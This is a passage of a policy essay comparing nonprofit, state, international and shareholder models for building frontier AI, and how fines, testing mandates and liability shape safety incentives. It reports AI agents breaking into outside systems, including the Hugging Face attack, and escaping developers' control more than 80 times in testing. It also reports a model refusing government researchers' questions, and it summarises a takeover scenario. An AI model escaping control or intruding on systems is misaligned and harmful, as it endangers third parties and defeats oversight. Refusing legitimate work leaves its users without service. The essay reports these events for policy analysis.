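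| EleutherAI | Under about $3.3 million a year in early 2025 | At least 150 years |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million from two governments | Less than half of one model |

A nonprofit that built one frontier model would have to keep spending heavily to stay at the frontier. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.6 billion on computing beyond what it used to serve paying customers. The entire endowment of the foundation behind Ai2 would cover less than three months of spending at that rate.

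AI itself may make philanthropy much richer. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued its foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025. The donations Anthropic's founders have promised would be worth about $112 billion at the listing price. That sum would pay for more than eight years of Anthropic's research computing at the early 2026 rate, though costs are rising fast.

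A nonprofit could conceivably raise enough money to develop frontier AI, but the money would come from shares in the companies it wanted to replace. The donors would have to sell those shares before a crash, then fund a competitor to the company that had made them rich. The OpenAI Foundation has so far funded other causes, such as health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children.

### Safe Superintelligence

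Ilya Sutskever tried another way to escape commercial pressure. In 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a for-profit company that said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Until then, it would have no customers and so no product launches to rush.

SSI had raised $7 billion from investors by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had put in a large part of that a month earlier. Neither company disclosed the amount, but *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) puts it at $5 billion, while The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a report of "several billion" on top of more than $3 billion raised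 before. SSI said the deal would let it expand its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

SSI kept its promise for at least two years. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that when Nvidia invested, SSI had no product and had never given a public demonstration, yet was worth about $32 billion. Globes reported a month later that SSI might be about to unveil a product. If that product is an ordinary language model, SSI will have given up the promise that set it apart.

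Patient investors can sustain a company without revenue for a while, especially if Sutskever is right that progress now depends more on new ideas than on larger models. But SSI's $7 billion would cover less than five months of Anthropic's computing bill. Its investors also expect a return, which SSI can provide only by building superintelligence. If a rival gets there first, SSI's shares may be worth little, whereas a company with ordinary products would still have customers. SSI will also have to convince investors again when it next needs money. Nvidia invested only after getting what the companies called rare access to SSI's secret research.

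Secrecy also makes SSI's safety hard to judge. In 2025 SSI discouraged its roughly 20 employees from naming it on LinkedIn and made job candidates lock their phones in a signal-blocking cage, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. A company that sells nothing avoids pressure to launch, but it has no users to discover its model's faults while the model is too weak for those faults to do harm.

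### Racing for a mission

Nonprofit status removes the profit motive but leaves other reasons to hurry. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it set out to build artificial general intelligence. People who believe that the first powerful AI will decide humanity's future, and that they are more careful than their rivals, can conclude that they have a duty to build it first. Coming second may be unacceptable to them, even though a founder who only wanted to be rich could settle for it in a large market.

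In the 2013 race model, e stands for the enmity between developers. Suppose there are two developers, one ahead by 0.1. If each considers the other's victory no better than a disaster (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If each would be almost as pleased to see the other finish safely (e = 0.1), the leader can adopt complete safety. Profit affects this result only through e, so a nonprofit would make the race safer only if it cared less about who won. A strong sense of mission could make it care less or more.

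LawZero has some protection against this, because it wants other developers to use its guardrails and so can succeed without beating them. It also chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But its funders have more competitive aims. In announcing the new funding, LawZero cited an "urgent need for sovereign leadership", and Canada's AI minister said he wanted AI built "on Canadian terms". If LawZero's method works, the governments funding it may want to keep the best version for themselves.

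### Checking other people's models

Nonprofits can influence frontier AI far more cheaply by testing it, measuring it and exposing broken promises, none of which requires a frontier training run. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, while The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute scrutinise companies' safety policies. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that Epoch, which tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That would pay for less than 5% of a $500 million model.

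The same list shows how much an evaluator can depend on one donor. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $26 million in 2026 alone. The funder's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and LawZero's donor Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. People rich enough to fund AI safety have often invested in AI too, though this doesn't mean either man influences the research.

Taking money from the companies whose models are being tested is riskier. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch withheld some problems so that it could check OpenAI's scores, which limited the damage. But the contract kept the funding secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, so outsiders could not take the conflict of interest into account before then. Epoch later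 admitted that it should have been more open.

Evaluators also need access that only the developer can give. Outsiders can pay to test a released model, but to find a danger before release they need the unreleased model and often the developer's internal records. METR has worked inside Anthropic by agreement, and an evaluator in that position knows it might not be invited back after a harsh report. Donations cannot fix this, because the developer can still refuse access.

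Companies can also hire the critics. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* listed several economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They include Chad Jones, whose research on how much to spend on AI risk predates his move. Median pay for American professors in economics, philosophy and political science is between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Access to unreleased systems may attract them even more than pay, and a nonprofit can offer neither on the same scale.

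## Should governments build frontier AI themselves?

A government can raise more money than any nonprofit can, and it does not have to sell a model to pay for it. It could leave a finished system unreleased for a year and still pay its bills. Public ownership removes the pressure from customers and shareholders, but the record of state-owned plants suggests that this alone does not make a builder careful. Fear of other governments also gives a government a strong reason to hurry.

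### Four ways for states to build

#### A national project

The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The army directed it, and companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the plants. An AI version would gather the leading companies' researchers and chips into one programme, by contract or by taking the companies over. The staff would work at guarded sites, and the government would stop anyone else in the country from training comparable models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

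A national project could make AI safer by ending the race between American companies. It could also improve the security of model weights, the companies' weakest area in the study of their White House commitments.

#### A CERN for AI

In a "CERN for AI", member states would share a computing centre, and scientists from all of them could study models that no single member could afford to train. The states would share it in the same way that more than 20 states share CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on the council. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

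A CERN for AI could copy CERN's cost-sharing more easily than its open publishing. Criminals could do far more with the weights of a frontier model than with a paper on the Higgs boson, so the project would have to give up either some openness or some capability. It would also need far more money than CERN, whose annual budget of about 1.4 billion Swiss francs would cover less than two months of Anthropic's research computing at the early 2026 rate.

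#### An Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, has the most detailed design, although the group calls it work in progress. The design borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Here AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

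The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the models. Votes would depend on shares:

- The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them.
- Countries that agreed to stop frontier training would share 10%.
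- Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies among them would have no vote.

The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, as could any four other founders together.

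A government that controlled the data centres could ignore a vote, so Forethought adds physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

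Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so the project would speed up AI at first. The aim is a lead large enough for the project to pause at dangerous moments. The cost is very uncertain. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but the growth rate in the *International AI Safety Report* implies a cost closer to $40 billion in 2030. The larger figure may include building the data centres.

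The US government would have to want this arrangement. It would get a secure supply of chips and partners to share the cost, and those partners could also pressure it by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

#### Public open models

Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, serves a different purpose. Public models like it give countries an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights. The training text covers more than 1,000 languages.

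Existing open public models do not slow the race, because they are well behind the frontier. If a government released a frontier model openly, it could never recall the copies. Open public models therefore make most sense at a level of capability that companies have already shown to be reasonably safe.

### Keeping companies as builders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies rather than governments develop AGI, and that people, charities and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in those companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some classes of share could carry more votes than others. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous model, but it would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

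Bostrom's main argument is that property rights are already well established, while a new international body would take years to negotiate. Foreign governments with shares would also have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

Bostrom argues that his model would be less unequal than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so even if they all had equal stakes in a national project, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership today. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and they are a poor guide to who has control. For example, anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, but the founders can still outvote them.

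Open Global Investment also leaves the profit motive in place. Bostrom does not say whether there should be one company or several. The choice matters a great deal for safety because several companies would still race each other.

| Proposal | Who pays? | Who builds? | Who decides on release? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One country's taxpayers | The state and its contractors | That country's government | A military race; too much power in one government |
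| CERN for AI | Member states | A shared laboratory | A council of member states | Slow decisions; leaks of powerful models |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and investors | Companies under contract | The United States with at least five other founders | The United States takes over |
| Public open models | Taxpayers | Universities and public institutes | The developers | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
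| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Companies | Company boards, within the host country's rules | Commercial pressure remains |

### When should the state produce something itself?

The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard answer in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A contract can specify the size of a cell but not everything about how guards should treat prisoners. A private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it looks hard for ways to cut costs, including cuts that lower quality in ways the contract does not cover. A public manager needs the government's approval for such cuts and gains little from them, but also gains little from improvements and so looks less hard for those too.

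The table gives an invented example. The contractor can sell an improvement to the government for half its value. The public manager receives only a quarter of the net benefit of any idea, because the government could carry out much of it without the manager.

| Idea | Effort to develop it | Benefit or harm | Contractor's reward | Public manager's reward | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
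| Cut costs | $5 million | Saves $10 million but lowers quality by $8 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | −$3 million |
| Improve quality | $8 million | Raises quality by $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | +$12 million |

Society gains $9 million under the contractor, who pursues both ideas, and nothing under the public manager, who pursues neither. If there is no improvement to discover, the contractor only cuts costs and society loses $3 million, so public production is better. The state should therefore produce a service itself when innovation matters less and cost-cutting can do serious harm that no contract can prevent. Hart and his colleagues thought that the case for public provision was very strong for the police and armed forces, and that contracting out suited rubbish collection and weapons production.

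Frontier AI meets the first condition because nobody can write a contract that specifies how hard a tester should look for a flaw no one has seen. The model also assumes that the savings from a cut are at least as large as the harm it does, but skipping a few weeks of AI testing could contribute to a disaster that costs thousands of times the savings.

Innovation matters a great deal in AI, including in safety. Researchers do not yet know how to control very capable systems, so a state laboratory that carefully applied today's methods could still fail. Companies have developed many of the existing methods, and their researchers move freely from one company to another. Like companies, a government could offer high pay and interesting problems, but civil-service rules and security clearances would make that harder.

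The theory also assumes that the government cares about quality. A defence ministry that wanted a new model before a foreign rival got one might approve the cuts that a cautious owner would refuse.

However, the owner of the models need not develop them itself. In Forethought's design, companies do the research while the project owns the models, so a contractor could not release a model to save time. A contractor could still do careless work that the project failed to notice.

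### Is public ownership safer in practice?

David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared thousands of public and private American power plants, hospitals and water utilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than similar private ones to break the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to commit its most serious category of violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Regulators were also 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act.

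Their explanation is political. A fine hurts a public manager less than it hurts an owner, because taxpayers pay it. A mayor who raises water prices to fund repairs can lose votes, and a regulator that punishes another part of government makes powerful enemies. Most of these facilities belonged to local governments, so a national AI laboratory might behave differently, but it would probably be even harder for a regulator to punish.

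Nuclear power provides evidence on whether the profit motive undermines safety. About half of America's commercial reactors were sold after states opened their electricity markets to competition, mostly around 2000. The sellers were utilities whose prices the state regulated, and the buyers were companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors produced more power.

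Hausman's result shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a hazardous plant more dangerous. It does not show that private owners are safer than public ones, because most of the sellers were private too. Federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant, and a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so reliability is profitable. An AI company has no comparable inspectors and can keep selling a model with a hidden flaw. Hausman's measures, such as unplanned shutdowns, also cannot directly show the risk of a very rare disaster.

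The American nuclear weapons complex is the closest precedent for a national AI project, and its record is bad. The Atomic Energy Commission both made the weapons material and judged the safety of its own plants. At Hanford, in Washington State, officials deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment in 1949, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Hanford still has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, about a third of which have probably leaked. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over environmental crimes, and the contractor running it later pleaded guilty. Cleaning up the whole complex will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

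Private contractors ran many of these plants, so public operation was not the only problem. But the government owned the plants, set their production targets and kept information about them secret. Outside environmental regulators gained real power over the complex only after a 1984 court ruling and a 1992 change in the law.

A state can do better. The US Navy says it has run reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Its nuclear programme has very strict training and a single powerful head who serves for eight years. An AI project could copy that discipline, but the Navy runs designs it understands well, whereas frontier developers keep building systems that nobody has studied before.

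### Racing, secrecy and power

A national project would replace a race between companies with a race between states. In a 2013 model of AI races, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between competitors, so this shift could affect safety by changing either the lead or the enmity.

Suppose an American company leads its nearest rival by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, so its safety level is 0.2. The government then merges the American companies, which leaves a Chinese project 0.3 behind as the nearest rival. If enmity stayed the same, safety would rise to 0.6. If each state regarded the other's victory as no better than a disaster, enmity would be 1 and safety would rise only to 0.3. If the merger also alarmed China into spending more and the lead fell below 0.2, the national project would be less safe than the company it replaced. An international project avoids part of this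 problem by including more countries, but under Forethought's proposal China would not be a founding member and could join only later.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. A secret AI project would probably exclude the journalists and independent evaluators who have exposed problems at companies, and an employee who publicly disclosed problems could go to prison. Some secrecy is necessary to prevent theft, so a government would need inspectors with security clearances who did not answer to the project's leaders.

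The worst political risk is that whoever controls the project could stop answering to anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out how this could happen:

1. The people who run the first AGI project decide whose instructions the AI follows.
2. The AI quickly improves itself until it is far more capable than people and any rival system.
3. The project can then automate most of the economy, build an army and stop others from catching up.
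4. It has become a world government in practice, and any power it gives back is by choice.

The third step depends on very fast, sustained improvement, which may never come. If it does, a company is the builder least likely to end up ruling, because its own government can watch it and take control of it by force. Only other countries could restrain a government that built the system itself.

Forethought still thinks this danger favours a government-led project, provided that several democracies share control. Corporate boards were never meant to hold political power, and a company's AI might end up obeying its chief executive. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful company at the last moment, which could produce a national project without the safeguards that years of preparation might have provided. These are reasonable arguments for preparing an international project,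 but much weaker ones for a project under one country's control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic to drop limits on how the government could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

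In February Anthropic rejected a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove those limits. On 3 March he declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This let the Pentagon refuse to buy Claude and bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (FASCSA) |
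|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

The first row comes from Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because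 since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The request still seemed to be pending in early December.

#### The government's argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued on CNBC that a supplier that forbids weapons development is a risk to the military's supply chain, because that chain consists of weapons developers. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications", which is much broader than the two limits Anthropic emphasises.

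The Pentagon also feared that Claude would refuse an order during an operation and people would die as a result. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found the fear reasonable and held that the supplier did not need to have hostile intent.

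A democratic argument also supports the government's position. Voters elect the president, and Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do. Nobody elected Anthropic's founders, so it is not obvious that they should be able to veto a lawful operation.

#### The case against the designation

The Pentagon could have bought from another developer if it disliked Anthropic's terms. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The company also argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. The dissenting judge agreed that the law required malicious intent.

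The government's evidence has weaknesses. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates. The Pentagon also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. That is hard to reconcile with a fear that the model was too unreliable for war, though replacing it immediately might have been more dangerous.

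Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Even so, its total sales kept growing fast.

The dispute counts against a national project. If the Pentagon had built Claude, it would not have needed Anthropic's agreement, and the limits on its use would have depended on Congress, the courts and the willingness of staff to object. A private developer adds another party that can refuse, but this protection is fragile because another company can accept the terms the first one rejects.

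It also shows how much restraint a host government would need under Bostrom's model. He wants the government to respect an AI company's independence, but the Pentagon punished one company over a contract term while still depending on its products.

### Nationalisation and public stakes

Some people on the American left want the state to take over AI companies. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, opposes any bailout of the owners. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would end the owners' profits, but it could give the security state more control over the technology.

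Other proposals would leave the companies in business and give the public a share. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, and its income could pay for housing, dividends to citizens and other needs (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). The bill would cover AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue. The government would get equal representation on their boards and could block decisions that harmed the public, according to 华尔街见闻's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税* (2026).

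A half stake in Anthropic alone was worth about $750 billion at the price of its share sale. A government that depended on income from such a stake would lose money whenever a company delayed a model, so it would have a large financial reason not to use its power to block a dangerous release.

A "golden share" avoids that conflict because it gives the government a veto without a large share of the profits. Nonvoting public shares give the public a share of the profits but no veto. Kim describes both ideas in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, alongside a larger public role in computing and electricity modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company created in the 1930s. The golden share is better for safety, though its value depends on whether the officials who hold it can understand the danger in time. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Anthropic has voluntarily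 committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which is a form of profit sharing. That stake could not outvote the founders even with full voting rights.

President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership. In June he suggested making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Kyrylenko objected that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington (*AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, 2026). The free-market R Street Institute rejects both government ownership and government control (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Wilkins and Tucker reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes (*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, 2026).

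#### Would Washington slow down?

The current US government does not want to slow AI. In September Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He sees AI as a contest with China that America must win with as little regulation as possible (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). He also told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), which makes a project like Forethought's very unlikely during his presidency.

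In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The administration does accept some safety measures. On 3 December it agreed with six companies on a timetable for carrying out a voluntary accord, including hiring external auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). But a national project under this government would probably begin with orders to stay ahead of China, and its managers would need the president's permission to wait.

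## Can law make safety pay for private developers?

A law can stop a careful company from falling behind a careless one, because every company it covers has to pay for the same precautions. Whether today's laws do this depends on the size of the penalties, the chance of getting caught and which rivals the laws don't cover.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two careful companies earn 3 each and two hurried ones earn 1 each. Hurrying earns a company 1 more than care whatever its rival does, so a fine with an expected cost above 1 makes care the better choice. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 2. With a large enough fine, both companies earn 3 instead of 1, so each has a selfish reason to want a law that restrains it. But if the law covers only one of them, the other still hurries, and the company that obeys the law earns 0.

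### What is already law

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply? | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Anyone offering such a model in the EU; extra duties generally start at 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
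| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
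| California SB 813 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers that volunteer | Assessment by an independent organisation | None for staying out |

Illinois also passed a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 315, in 2026.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that weakened the draft bill by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and letting developers keep risk assessments of internal models from the public.

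SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), lets California designate organisations to assess AI models. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary. An earlier version might have given certified developers some protection in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Without that protection, a developer's main reason to take part is to impress customers.

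### Would the fines deter anyone?

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected fine is about five and a half days of revenue. A company deciding whether to skip a month of required safety work would compare that expected fine with the profit from releasing its model a month early.

The table does this for a company with annual sales of $81 billion, Anthropic's annualized rate at the end of October. It assumes that regulators catch half of all violations and always impose the maximum penalty.

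| How much does the new model raise sales? | Extra sales from releasing a month early | Expected EU fine | Expected SB 53 fine for one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.33 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.0005 billion |
| 20% | $1.33 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.0005 billion |
| 50% | $3.33 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.0005 billion |

The EU fine exceeds the extra sales if the new model raises sales by less than about 18%. If a third of the extra money goes on running the model, marketing and partners' fees, the company keeps only two-thirds as profit, and the fine would deter any release that raises sales by less than about 27%. It would stop a company from rushing out a routine update but not a breakthrough, which is the release most likely to be dangerous.

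SB 53's maximum fine equals about six and a half minutes of the same company's sales. In the 20% case, a developer would have to commit roughly 2,700 violations before the expected fines matched the extra sales. Restoring the $10 million maximum would only lower that number to about 270. A federal draft from June 2026 proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A month-long violation could then cost $30 million, or a little over three hours of sales.

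Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and the EU calculates its cap from the previous year's turnover, which can be much lower than current sales at a company growing this fast. The EU's power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent. If a company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing that market for six months would cost it 36 days of total revenue, more than three times the maximum fine.

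### Disclosure duties and mandatory testing

Disclosure changes a company's incentives only if somebody acts on the information, such as a customer who cancels a contract or a researcher who turns down a job. A disclosure duty is cheap to meet and easy to impose, which is why most American laws started with it. But when a law punishes a company for breaking its own published promises, the safest response is to promise little, as Anthropic did in the framework it wrote for SB 53. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too.

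Mandatory testing with a power to block release works more directly. If no company can sell a model until it passes, a company gains nothing by skipping the tests. The company that is best at safety passes first and sells first, so safety research becomes a way to beat competitors to market. A licence can therefore do more than a fine. But the regulator has to know what a safe model looks like, and if it gets this wrong, it will hold back harmless models or approve dangerous ones. The EU requires developers to test their largest models but does not make them wait for official approval.

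Congress is considering outside assessment in the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo annual audits of whether they followed it. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. SB 53 allows a company to follow a weak framework, which the verifier's review would catch.

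The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed this approach, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law, and that the government could revoke a bad verifier's licence. However, a verifier that needs customers has a reason to be lenient, and revoking its licence after a mistake leads to catastrophe would be too late. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Fathom itself wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

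### Liability and the California suit

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which helps to correct the externality as long as the company can afford the bill. The effect depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has a reason to be careful but no reason to ask whether a risky model is worth building at all. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, so it has to weigh the whole expected harm against the profit. Courts also don't have to decide how much testing was reasonable for a technology that few judges understand.

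In its March framework, the White House proposed that states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their product to break the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This would narrow liability by removing state penalties on developers for misuse, one of the harms that market pressure is least likely to prevent.

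California is now testing how far older laws reach. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. It is the first suit by a state over AI cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems.
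- Its unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were attacks on outsiders. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it kept constant watch (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

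California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every user whom OpenAI had misled, a million users would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The larger kind of count is possible, since in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge had counted misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants individually. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order to change how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the money, because a judge would then supervise a frontier developer's testing.

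OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also broken into outside systems. This does not excuse OpenAI, but a penalty for OpenAI alone would mostly help its rivals, whereas a ruling that applied to all four companies would make careless testing more expensive for all of them.

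The suit could also encourage companies to disclose less, since much of the state's case comes from what OpenAI reported about itself. OpenAI may already be disclosing less for this reason. According to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (CyberScoop, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Liability therefore works better when companies are also required to report incidents.

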